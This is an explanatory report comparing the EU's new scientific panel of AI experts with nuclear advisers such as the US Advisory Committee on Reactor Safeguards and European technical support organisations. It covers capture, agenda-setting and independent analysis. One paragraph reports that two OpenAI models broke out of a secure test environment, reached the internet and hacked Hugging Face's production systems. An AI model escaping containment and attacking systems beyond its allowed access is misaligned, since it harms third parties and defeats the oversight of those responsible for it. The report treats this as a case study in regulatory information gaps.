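# Independent expert advisers for AI regulators, compared with those of nuclear regulators

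## Why regulators use outside experts, and the three kinds of body compared here

Regulators of complex technologies often take advice from scientists and engineers who do not work for the regulator or, at least in principle, for the companies it oversees. In the United States, a committee of such experts has advised on the safety of nuclear reactors since the 1950s. Several European countries maintain permanent technical organisations for much the same purpose. In June 2026, the European Union appointed a panel of 60 experts to help enforce its law on artificial intelligence.

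Regulators need outside experts because the companies they regulate know more about their own products. A company that designs a reactor or trains an AI model has the test records and the abandoned designs, and it employs the engineers who remember why they abandoned them. The regulator receives only some of this information, usually in a form the company chose, and has to trust any claim it cannot check.

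A reactor designer may report that the fuel would stay below the legal temperature limit after a pipe break. That prediction comes from a computer simulation, typically the designer's own. A reviewer can question the report's assumptions, but someone has to run a different simulation to find out whether the original is wrong. Similarly, when a developer reports that an AI model failed to help testers plan a cyberattack, the result alone doesn't show whether the model can't do it or the testers gave up after an afternoon.

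A regulator may lack documents, people who can read them critically, or the means to redo the work behind them. Legislators can give the regulator the power to demand documents. A few experienced specialists can make the reading much more critical, since they may notice a possible accident that the designer never considered. Redoing the work takes salaried staff, software and months, which part-time reviewers rarely have. Expert bodies differ a good deal in which of these shortages they can fill.

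### Capture, and dependence without capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, through money, careers, or reliance on the industry's information. Money and careers are the familiar routes. An official who hopes for a job at a company, or an adviser whose laboratory depends on its grants, may avoid asking it hard questions. This can happen without bribery, and the person may sincerely believe that the questions weren't worth asking.

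Relying on the industry's information is a separate problem because it can occur without a conflict of interest. An official with no shares, no grants and no plans to leave public service may still see only what the company hands over. In both cases the regulator may keep agreeing with the company, but the remedies differ. Public declarations of interests and bans on industry employment address money and careers, but they do not help an honest reviewer who has only the company's summary. That reviewer needs access to the underlying data or a way to rerun the test.

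The remedies can work against each other. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put salaries at the EU's AI regulator at $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Many of the people who best understand how those companies test their models therefore work for them, or recently did. A strict rule against industry ties excludes these people, so the regulator may have fewer conflicts of interest but understand the evidence less well.

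Events in July 2026 illustrated how regulators can depend on AI companies for information. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI law, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

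The EU's regulator could not yet compel anyone to tell it more, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August. It has since used them to send formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes how the EU's new expert panel contributed questions to these requests that autumn. The requests covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and the changes each company had made as a result. The experts presumably made the questions sharper, but the answers still come from the companies. Fines for misleading replies and a whistleblower channel give the companies reason to be truthful, but neither lets officials confirm that a list of incidents is complete.

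### The two regulators

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Its relevant rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and their providers, the companies or bodies that develop them and place them on the market. Providers must document their models, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties and must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The law defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights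 or society that can spread at scale (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

Only the European Commission can enforce these rules, and it must entrust the work to its AI Office (Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes an escalating set of powers. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model directly, with access that may extend to source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can impose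 fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied since August 2025 and the enforcement powers since August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The AI Office has few staff to exercise these powers, so it has an obvious use for outside experts. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*). Stan counted 36 in the evaluation unit in late July. Both 40 and 36 are far below the 160 supervisory staff that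 the group Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended for general-purpose models by 2030.

The American counterpart in this comparison is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees civilian reactors. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was responsible for both developing and regulating nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving regulation to the NRC and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* describes the NRC's structure. It is headed by five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms for staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party. A large professional staff evaluates each application and makes a recommendation, and the commissioners make the final decision on a reactor licence.

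An applicant for a reactor licence has to wait for a licensing decision, but a provider of a general-purpose AI model needs no licence from the AI Office before release, so there is no equivalent point at which its work must wait for experts' advice.

### A committee, a permanent organisation and a panel on call

An advisory committee is a group of part-time outside experts who review a regulator's work and give non-binding advice. The nuclear example is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which Congress established to advise the NRC's commissioners on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, most of the committee's meetings are open to the public, and it reports directly to the commissioners and is independent of the NRC's staff. The commissioners therefore get a second opinion on their staff's work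 as well as on the applicant's. The Atomic Energy Act caps the committee at fifteen members, who serve four-year terms and are paid by the day.

A technical support organisation (TSO), such as Bel V in Belgium or GRS in Germany, is a permanent body of salaried specialists that carries out safety analysis and research for a nuclear regulator. Its engineers can make their own calculations instead of only reviewing someone else's, and they stay long enough to build up software, data and knowledge of past cases.

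The EU's scientific panel is a large pool of experts on call, set up under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The Commission appoints up to 60 people for renewable two-year terms, and for each task it may pick a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It filled all 60 places in June 2026. According to the Commission, most members work in academia and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations with links to the public sector. A separate Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed at the same time, does include industry. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes both bodies.

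| | ACRS | Nuclear TSO | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 15 members | From dozens of staff to more than a thousand | Up to 60 members |
| Employment | Part-time, four-year terms | Permanent, salaried | On call, two-year renewable terms |
| Who appoints | The NRC's commissioners | The organisation hires its own staff | The European Commission |
| Who pays | The NRC | Governments and, in some countries, reactor operators through fees | The Commission, for tasks that the AI Office requests |
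| Main product | Written advice to the commissioners | Its own safety analyses and research | Opinions, recommendations and qualified alerts |

A qualified alert is a reasoned warning about a general-purpose model that the panel may send to the AI Office under the European Commission's *Article 90*. Members may start work on one without a request. But the pay rule covers only rapporteurs and contributors on tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who prepares an alert unprompted is apparently not paid for it.

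In form the panel is closer to an advisory committee than to a TSO. Its members have their main jobs elsewhere, and they are appointed by the institution they advise, which need not follow their advice. The panel is more like a TSO in one respect, because the Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf, which is analysis rather than review. But the Commission would then be engaging an individual for a specific task. The implementing regulation gives the panel no laboratory, computing budget or research staff of its own, and its secretariat comes from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. If anything on the EU side resembles a TSO, it is probably the AI Office's safety unit together with the Joint Research Centre, and the safety unit is part of the regulator.

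The EU's legal texts do not show that it modelled its panel on nuclear practice. The implementing regulation does not refer to any nuclear regulator or its advisers. The word "Euratom", the name of the European nuclear community, appears in it only in the titles of other EU acts, on budgets and information security. The AI Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which legislators explain a law's purpose, supply no link either. ai-act-law.eu lists two of them as relevant to the panel. The European Commission's *Recital 151* covers the choice of experts and help for national authorities, its *Recital 163* covers alerts and requests for information, and neither mentions nuclear safety. This report makes the comparison because the regulators share a common problem, and because nuclear regulators have had decades to learn how their advisers succeed and fail, while the AI panel first met in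 person in November 2026.

### Independent, candid, heeded

Judging whether such a body works involves three questions, which can have different answers: is the advice independent of industry, is it candid, and does the regulator act on it?

Experts' independence depends on both their financial and career ties and the source of their facts. A panel whose members declare no conflicts of interest still depends on the company for its facts if it sees only company summaries.

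Candour means that the experts write down what they think, including what the regulator would rather not read. Pressure on them can come from the regulator as well as from industry. Stein recounts that in 2011 four of the NRC's commissioners wrote to President Obama's chief of staff, accusing their chairman, Gregory Jaczko, of intimidating the NRC's staff and the ACRS. These were colleagues' allegations, and Jaczko had firm defenders in Congress, but a rule against industry money would not have prevented the pressure the letter described.

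A regulator can take its experts seriously without always following their advice, since advisers can be wrong and the regulator may have good reasons to disagree. It shows that it takes them seriously when it changes a decision because of their advice, or gives a reasoned answer when it doesn't. It is hard to establish that advice changed a decision, because a regulator that follows a recommendation may have intended to do the same thing anyway.

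The answers can differ for the same committee. Suppose a nuclear regulator has a committee of ten retired professors, none of whom owns shares in a reactor company or has ever worked for one. A company applies to operate a new reactor whose backup cooling pump failed to start in four of fifty tests, and the committee has the full test records. Most members privately think the pump needs a new design. But the regulator's director decides who gets another term on the committee, and has let it be known that the licence should be ready by spring. The committee writes a letter recommending "continued attention to pump reliability". The director accepts the recommendation in full and asks the company for a yearly report on the pump.

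The committee was independent of industry, and the regulator did what its experts advised, so a count of accepted recommendations would show a perfect record. The failure was a lack of candour, which neither that count nor the members' declarations of interests would reveal.

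## Who decides what the experts review

Outside experts can review a reactor application because the law requires it, because the regulator asks them to, or because they choose to. If the regulator picks every topic, it can keep its advisers away from the decisions it least wants them to examine, and it then has no advice on those decisions to overrule.

The ACRS works in all of these ways. Under the NRC's *§ 1.13 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, it reviews applications to build and operate reactors, as well as matters that the commissioners or the Department of Energy refer to it, and may examine other safety questions on its own initiative. Congress first required it to carry out reviews in 1957, after a dispute over a reactor on Lake Erie.

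### A committee that the AEC could ignore

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee in June 1947 to judge the hazards of reactors, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*. The physicist Edward Teller chaired it for six years. *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (Nuclear News, 2023) repeats his later remark that the committee was about as popular, and as necessary, as a traffic cop. In 1950 the AEC added the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems to advise on where to put reactors, considering matters such as population density, water and earthquakes. The two committees' work overlapped, and in July 1953 the AEC merged them into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS).

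No law required the AEC to consult the merged committee or to show anyone the committee's reports. But the AEC relied heavily on the committee because it had only recently hired its own hazard reviewers.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, to be named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, which uses high-speed neutrons to split its fuel and to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which can also serve as fuel. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. In *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation, Mazuzan and Walker (1985) rank it as the most technically sophisticated design in the first round of the AEC's programme for privately built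 reactors.

The closest thing to operating experience came from a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho. In November 1955, part of its core melted within two seconds during an experiment whose designers knew this could happen. Earlier tests had shown that under some conditions the chain reaction sped up as the core got hotter. Engineers want overheating to slow the reaction down.

The committee heard the company's case on 3 June 1956, and its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent its conclusions to the AEC three days later. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at the site. But they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run there without endangering the public. They wanted a clear demonstration that the new design could not behave as the Idaho reactor had. They also wanted evidence that the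 containment building would hold if fuel melted and collapsed into a mass that restarted the chain reaction. A larger experimental breeder might have supplied some of the answers, but the AEC was still designing it. The members doubted that the data would arrive before the company wanted to start operating unless the AEC expanded its research. Even then, they found it "impossible to say" whether the data would come in time.

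The wording was a compromise. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard applied physicist who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, told AEC staff that he was about 95 percent confident and that some colleagues were as little as 50 percent confident. He apparently meant confidence that the proposed experiments would give the assurance the committee wanted. Brooks thought the committee should take the most conservative view of the hazard and leave the AEC to decide how much risk to accept.

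The AEC treated the letter as an internal document. It became known because one of the AEC's commissioners, Thomas Murray, read its conclusions to a House subcommittee on 29 June while arguing for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. When Anderson demanded a copy, the AEC sent one with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee sent it back. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor a copy. Meanwhile its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told the House subcommittee that he intended to attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to permit the reactor.

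In July the company promised to run many of the tests the committee had recommended. The AEC's staff agreed with the committee about the problems but were more optimistic about solving them. The commissioners voted three to one for a construction permit, with Murray against, and added the word "conditional" to stress that the company would have to resolve the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August and released the committee's letter in October.

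A week after the vote, McCullough told his colleagues that, in his view, the AEC had not gone against their advice, since it clearly intended to tie the project to its research programme. He may have been right. But people in Michigan could not judge for themselves while the AEC was deciding, because the agency, which was both promoting and licensing the reactor, also controlled who could read the experts' doubts.

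### What Congress wrote into the law

Anderson ordered a study of the AEC's licensing procedures. Hoping to avoid legislation, the AEC began publishing more of its staff's safety analysis. Under the new procedure, it gave notice in December 1956 that it proposed to permit two small reactors, one for testing and one for industrial research. The ACRS had reviewed neither. Harold Price, the AEC's head of licensing, assured the commissioners that they would consult the committee before the reactors operated. This order may have been sensible for small reactors, but it showed that the AEC could still decide when its experts reviewed a project.

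Anderson introduced a bill in March 1957 to take that choice away. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026) trace its passage in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*. The head of General Electric's atomic products division supported giving the committee formal status and publishing its reports. Insurers, who were about to cover reactor accidents, wanted a strong and impartial committee, though one insurance executive feared that publicity would discourage people from serving on it. The Joint Committee argued that "full, free, and frank discussion in public" was the surest way to make reactors safe. Congress passed the provisions later that year as part of the Price-Anderson Act, which dealt mainly with compensation for nuclear accidents.

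Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act now govern the committee's work. Section 29 (42 USC 2039) sets the committee's size and its members' terms. Under this section, the Commission appoints the members, who choose their own chairman. They review safety studies and licence applications "referred to" them, advise on hazards and standards, and perform other duties the Commission requests.

Under section 182b, the committee "shall review each application" for a commercial power reactor or a testing facility and must submit a report, which becomes part of the public record unless security classification prevents it. So although the Commission picks the experts, it cannot choose which new power reactors they review. Under section 29 alone, the committee would see only the applications referred to it, and the regulator would control most of the agenda. The committee still depends on referrals for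 some other facilities, such as smaller research reactors.

The AEC interpreted the 1957 law as also covering every amendment to an existing permit or licence, and minor changes soon filled the committee's calendar. By 1961 applicants were presenting the same material twice, first to the AEC and then to the committee. The committee's chairman, Frank Gifford, told Congress that its members did not want to consider each change "down to the thread of every nut and bolt", but did want to see all the substantial ones.

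William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, suggested going further and letting the committee, rather than the Commission, decide whether to review each application. He argued that the committee existed to check the staff's work, and that it would be a doubtful check if the staff in effect decided when it applied. In 1962 Congress made reviews of amendments optional but gave the choice to the Commission. Reviews of new power reactors stayed compulsory.

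### From the staff's evaluation to a vote

When the company Kairos Power applied for a permit to build Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt, the committee had to review the application because section 182b requires it to do so for testing facilities.

The NRC's staff first evaluated the application and wrote up their findings in an advanced safety evaluation report, a nearly final version that the committee could examine. A subcommittee does much of the detailed questioning of the staff and the applicant, often beginning before the staff have finished their evaluation. The subcommittee met five times on Hermes, for about 53 hours in all.

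The case then went to the full committee, which meets roughly ten times a year. Bowen and colleagues describe its review as a top-down look at the core safety issues, whereas the staff check compliance with the rules. The committee closes a session to the public when it has to discuss a company's proprietary information.

The full committee finally votes on a report, which takes the form of a letter. Members who disagree can attach separate comments, but the letter gives the position of the committee as a whole. In *Recommendations of President's Commission on ACRS Role* (1980), members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called this collegial approach one of their main strengths. A licensing letter traditionally included a finding that the reactor posed "no undue risk to the health and safety of the public". In the NRC's *ACRS Review of License Applications* (1980), one commissioner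 worried that such a formal finding could make it awkward for the committee to object in later cases to a design feature it had already accepted.

The Hermes letter came 3.1 months after the staff's advanced report. The members recommended the permit without changes to the staff's evaluation, but listed novel features that Kairos would have to deal with when it applied for an operating licence. The staff published their final evaluation about a month later, and the NRC issued the permit in 2023. (What the staff must do with a letter that does ask for changes is a matter for a later section.)

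Kairos then applied to build Hermes 2, which had the same type of design. This time the subcommittee met three times, for about 19 hours, and the letter came 1.4 months after the advanced report. So the law requires the committee to review a reactor but lets it decide how thoroughly, and its members can spend far less time on a design they already know.

A compulsory review can also lead the committee to take up work of its own choosing. While reviewing the Dresden-2 reactor in the 1960s, its members grew concerned that large steel reactor vessels might fail. They debated whether to treat this as a problem with Dresden or with reactors in general, then wrote a favourable letter on Dresden-2 and, at the same time, a separate report on reactor vessels. Nobody had asked for the second report, as far as the Nuclear News account shows. The members might not have written it then if they had not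 been reviewing Dresden-2.

### The committee asks for fewer reviews

The campaign to end compulsory review began well before the accident that made it prominent. By the early 1970s the AEC was receiving many more applications, and it proposed a bill that would let the committee skip a review by telling the Commission in writing that none was warranted. The Commission could still insist on one. The committee's chairman welcomed the proposal in *AEC Proposed "Discretionary ACRS Review" Legislation* (Siess, 1972). He expected little change for a year or two, but thought the committee could waive an appreciable number of reviews once companies were building standard designs. He also wanted the committee to keep the authority to review whatever it thought appropriate, so that nobody could suspect it of losing independence.

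A later AEC proposal, which reached Congress in 1974, would have given the choice to the commissioners instead. The newly created NRC reversed this in 1975 and proposed leaving the choice to the committee. Kerr (1975), in *NRC Proposed Amendment to the Siting and Licensing Provisions*, told Congress that the committee's members unanimously supported that version. Congress adopted none of these bills.

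After part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, new supporters revived the idea. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended keeping the committee and strengthening it with a larger staff for independent analysis. The commission also recommended that the committee no longer have to review each licence application, but have the right to intervene as a party in the licensing hearing for any application it chose to review. It wanted the members to stay part-time because full-time federal employment might compromise their independence and quality.

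Joseph Hendrie, an NRC commissioner who had once chaired the committee, wrote in an NRC letter to Congress (1979) that ending compulsory review would benefit both the NRC and the nuclear industry. In January 1980 the committee's members agreed that they should be able to waive reviews, and expected each waiver to go on the public record. They also asked for ten more senior staff. Hendrie opposed giving the committee a right to intervene in hearings, and so did its members, who did not want to argue cases as a party or answer subpoenas. They proposed instead that licensing hearings treat all their recommendations as substantive issues.

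An internal NRC inquiry into the accident had meanwhile complained that the members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards were overworked, wrote cryptic letters and dealt with too narrow a range of problems. It too recommended that they not have to comment on every licence. The members agreed in the committee's *ACRS Comments on Recommendations of NRC Special Inquiry Group Regarding ACRS Activities* (1980), hoping for "a little breathing space" to take up broader questions.

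This unusual agreement did not lead to legislation. The NRC's plan of action after the accident included an item to seek a law ending the compulsory reviews. According to the NRC's *Task V.C*, the agency marked the item as resolved after changing its own rules in April 1981 to let the committee take part in writing safety regulations. That gave the members a way to raise general problems, but they still had to review every new reactor. The NRC's record contains no explanation of why the proposed legislation was dropped.

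In the 1980s, the committee gave more of its attention to broader questions about how plants operated and how the NRC regulated them. American companies ordered few new reactors in the following decades, which probably freed more of the members' time than any of the proposed bills would have.

### Who sets the EU panel's agenda

General-purpose AI models need no licence, so none has to go before the EU's scientific panel, and the AI Office can investigate a provider without asking the panel's opinion. The implementing regulation requires expert involvement only when the panel has itself raised a matter through a qualified alert and the AI Office decides to act on it. A rapporteur and two contributors must then advise on the measures.

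Most of the panel's work is likely to be assigned to it. Under Article 7 of the European Commission's regulation, the Commission chooses members for each task in consultation with the panel's Chair, taking account of expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security. It must consult members before appointing them, and they can express interest in a task. The Commission also appoints the Chair, after the panel recommends one of its members by majority vote, whereas the ACRS elects its own. The panel also adopts its rules of procedure by majority vote, but its secretariat must both propose and agree to them. The AI Office jointly runs the secretariat, so it can influence how its advisers organise their work.

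National regulators also have to go through the AI Office. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products, including AI systems, comply with the law. Under Article 14 these authorities can request the panel's help, but the AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate. It must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete request, or of receiving any further information it asks for, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it accepts, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

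Some filter is reasonable, since sixty part-time experts could not take every question from 27 countries, and the AI Office has to consider the panel's capacity and fair access for all of them. But the arrangement would be awkward if an authority thought the AI Office was wrong and wanted a second opinion, because it would need the AI Office's permission to get one.

A single sentence in Article 7 lets the panel act without a request from the regulator. Members may decide "at any time" to work on qualified alerts or other panel tasks on their own initiative. On paper, this power is at least as broad as the ACRS's power to start its own reviews, and no official can veto the start of the work.

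Completing work that the AI Office hasn't requested is harder than starting it. The Commission doesn't pay for such work, and a majority of the panel must support an alert before it is sent. The Chair may ask the secretariat to organise a public hearing to gather evidence only if at least three members request one. Only a rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a provider, and the Commission appoints rapporteurs, so a member who starts alone may have to work from public information. An ACRS member, by contrast, is paid by the day for any committee work, and the committee had the equivalent of 23 full-time federal staff in 2023.

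### What compulsory review costs

The American committee's guaranteed role takes up its members' limited time. In the 2023 fiscal year, twelve members held 10 full meetings and 47 subcommittee meetings and issued 22 reports. Federal rules limit each member to 130 working days a year, so reviewing familiar designs leaves less time for unfamiliar ones.

Compulsory reviews seem to delay licences less than critics suggest. Bowen and colleagues measured the gap between the staff's advanced report and the committee's letter for eight combined licences, which cover both building and operating a plant. The gap averaged 2.5 months out of 85, or about 3 percent. For the two Hermes permits, it was about 11 percent of a much shorter process. These figures leave out the hours that companies and NRC staff spend preparing for meetings, which nobody has published. Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman,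 co-wrote the report, which is favourable to the committee, but the dates behind its calculations are public.

Since 2000 the NRC has issued six early site permits, which approve a location before a company commits to building there. The committee recommended a change in only one case, Grand Gulf in Mississippi. Its members wanted the staff to be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the nearby river, and the staff went back to the company for more analysis. Skipping the other five reviews would have lost no recommendations, but someone would have had to know in advance to keep the Grand Gulf review.

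Deciding what to review is easier when a design is repeated. The committee made numerous recommendations on the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first to receive a licence for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. It made none on William States Lee, the fourth AP1000 project. If a company wants to build the same reactor again on a site the committee has already studied, the committee would probably learn very little from another full review.

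The harder question is who decides that a case is routine. Bowen and colleagues would give that decision to the committee, much as the 1975 bill did. They argue that the commissioners lack the committee's range of technical knowledge and would rely on staff who might not want their analysis examined. This seems right, and Kennedy made essentially the same argument in 1962. Giving the committee the decision isn't a complete safeguard, because the commissioners also decide whether to reappoint its members and could make clear which reviews they want waived. A written, public waiver would at least show outsiders that the committee had declined a case and let them question the decision.

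A regulator can more easily waive an expert review required by its own rules than one required by statute. The NRC's regulations, not section 182b, require the committee to review applications to extend a reactor's operating life, and in 2025 the NRC exempted two plants from that requirement. It could not have exempted a new power reactor from review without a change in the law.

The EU panel has the opposite problem. The AI Office can go years without hearing from it about a particular model unless the office asks or the panel's members organise an alert themselves. A rule like the one in the 1975 bill would send each new model with systemic risk to the panel unless the panel declined in writing. The Commission would then have to pay members for those reviews even if the AI Office didn't want them.

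## How a technical support organisation makes its own safety analysis

A technical support organisation (TSO) can check the numbers in a safety case by running the calculations itself. Outside experts who review the case don't necessarily have the means to do this. If the ACRS's members want to know what a temperature would be under a different assumption, they usually have to ask the designer or the NRC's staff to run the calculation again.

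A technical support organisation (TSO) can make its own analysis partly because it has far more time than an advisory committee. GRS, the German TSO, recorded about 378,000 hours of work in 2025, or some 47,000 eight-hour days, according to its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (2026). The twelve ACRS members of 2023 could have worked at most 1,560 days between them, given the federal limit of 130 each. GRS's total is about thirty times as large, though only some of its hours go into checking reactors, because it also works on nuclear waste and administers research grants.

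Permanent staff also build up tools. At Garching, near Munich, GRS's engineers write and test codes, the computer programs that simulate accidents in nuclear power plants. GRS has its own high-performance computers and keeps databases of technical details about plants in Germany and abroad. Codes depend on experiments to show, for example, how overheated fuel behaves when water reaches it. IRSN, France's Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety, spent 40 percent of its budget on research, according to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

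A TSO can also sit inside the regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards, counts such units as TSOs in *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018). Its list includes the NRC's research office, which in 2015 had 205 staff and €90 million in funding. The American commissioners can therefore get new calculations from their own agency as well as reviews from the ACRS. An in-house unit needs no contract and its staff know how the regulator works, but its managers answer to the agency, which may be embarrassed if the unit's results cast doubt on its decisions.

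The same list includes the nuclear directorate of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which has 260 staff. The centre also helps to run the AI panel's secretariat, so it has experience of supporting regulators in this way, though in the nuclear field rather than in AI.

### From the regulator's request to the operator's answers

An assessment begins with a request from the regulator, which might ask whether a reactor can safely run for another ten years. The regulator sets out the scope of the work in terms of reference. The operator supplies the safety case, a file of calculations, test results and arguments meant to show that the plant is safe. The TSO doesn't write or repair this file. The operator has the main responsibility for safety, and according to the IAEA, a TSO's assessment can never make up for a deficient analysis by the operator.

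In 2023 the Belgian government and the operator, ENGIE Electrabel, agreed to run the Doel 4 and Tihange 3 reactors for ten more years. Electrabel divided the project into parts such as ageing, design, and tests and inspections. Bel V, the Belgian TSO, analysed the studies, exchanged questions and answers with the company and attended technical meetings, according to Bel V's *Annual Report 2024* (2024). Inspections for the project found corrosion in Doel 4's outer containment building, which required several further analyses related to the reactor's restart that year. In late 2024 Electrabel submitted its summary reports and a list of improvements to make between 2025 and 2028, and Bel V began assessing them.

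More than a year before Bel V received the summary reports, Electrabel had accepted a clause in the 2023 agreement that required it to make its best efforts to produce electricity in the winter of 2025–26. The clause did not bind the nuclear regulator, but Bel V's engineers presumably knew that the government wanted electricity that winter.

No TSO can recalculate everything in a file of this size, so the IAEA's procedure starts with a preliminary analysis of the file and its risks. The TSO uses this to decide what to examine and which methods to use. A sensible choice would be the parts where the safety margin is thin, the method is new or a mistake would do the most harm. The TSO's engineers then do their own calculations, and someone cross-checks the results.

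### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are fictional. Suppose a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water. Emergency pumps will replace the water once diesel generators have started up to power them. The metal tubes that hold the fuel get 8 °C hotter for every second the water is delayed, and the regulator requires them to stay below 1,200 °C. In its file, the operator assumes that the water arrives after 30 seconds and gives a peak of 1,080 °C, which leaves a margin of 120 °C.

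The TSO first runs its own code with the operator's assumptions and gets 1,090 °C. The two codes give nearly the same temperature, so the TSO can change an assumption and be fairly sure that any large difference comes from that change.

The TSO's engineers ask where the 30 seconds came from. The operator replies that it is the design value for the generators. But the TSO has test records from similar plants, where slow generators sometimes delayed the water until 40 seconds. Ten more seconds add 80 °C, so the peak rises to 1,170 °C and the margin shrinks to 30 °C. The TSO also allows 50 °C for uncertainty in the calculation. With that allowance the tubes could reach 1,220 °C, so the operator has not shown that they would stay within the limit.

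| Calculation | Water arrives after | Peak temperature | Margin | Margin after allowing 50 °C for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's file | 30 seconds | 1,080 °C | 120 °C | 70 °C |
| TSO, same assumption | 30 seconds | 1,090 °C | 110 °C | 60 °C |
| TSO, slower generators | 40 seconds | 1,170 °C | 30 °C | −20 °C |
| TSO, after the operator's new evidence | 33 seconds | 1,114 °C | 86 °C | 36 °C |

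This does not prove that the reactor is unsafe. The operator might check the test records for its own generators and find that the water would never have taken longer than 33 seconds. The TSO would then calculate a peak of 1,114 °C, which is within the limit even with the allowance. It might accept the case on condition that the operator keeps testing the generators.

An experienced committee member could also have questioned the 30-second delay. But the fuel in a real reactor doesn't heat at a steady rate, so nobody could work out the effect of a longer delay by multiplying. The member would know that the fuel would get hotter, but not whether ten more seconds would use up a tenth of the margin or most of it.

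### The written opinion and the decision

The TSO's report to the regulator covers the question and its limits, the operator's position, and the TSO's own position, conclusions and any recommendations. With both positions in the report, the regulator can see how narrow a disagreement is, as in the example, where the operator and the TSO disagree only about a few seconds.

The TSO's own engineers may disagree with each other. The IAEA advises TSOs to record the different views and to involve senior managers in resolving them, and the final opinion may mention a lack of consensus "if needed". Managers therefore have considerable influence over whether the regulator hears about a dissent. Members of the ACRS have less time and worse tools than a TSO's salaried engineers, but they have other jobs to go back to and can attach separate comments to the committee's letter without asking a manager.

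The regulator then decides what to do. In France, IRSN routinely did such analyses for the nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). ASNR, which has since replaced both bodies, reports that IRSN delivered 399 pieces of work to ASN in 2024, including 179 expert opinions (ASNR, 2025).

The regulator may also control how the TSO's criticism reaches the operator. For example, the Belgian regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), sent the radioactive waste company Belgoprocess a letter containing Bel V's comments on the company's safety review. The IAEA's safety guide on the organisation of regulators recommends close supervision of contacts between experts and operators, so that nobody mistakes an expert's remark for an official demand. But a regulator that passes on the TSO's comments can also soften them, unless the TSO's original opinion is on record too.

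### What the regulator has to know for itself

Under the IAEA's safety requirements, a regulator must obtain expert advice where it needs it, "but this shall not relieve the regulatory body of its assigned responsibilities". The IAEA gave more detailed advice in *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (2013), which it replaced in 2018 with a broader guide on the organisation of regulators that has an appendix on external experts. Membership of the IAEA does not bind a country to its standards, but many national regulators follow them.

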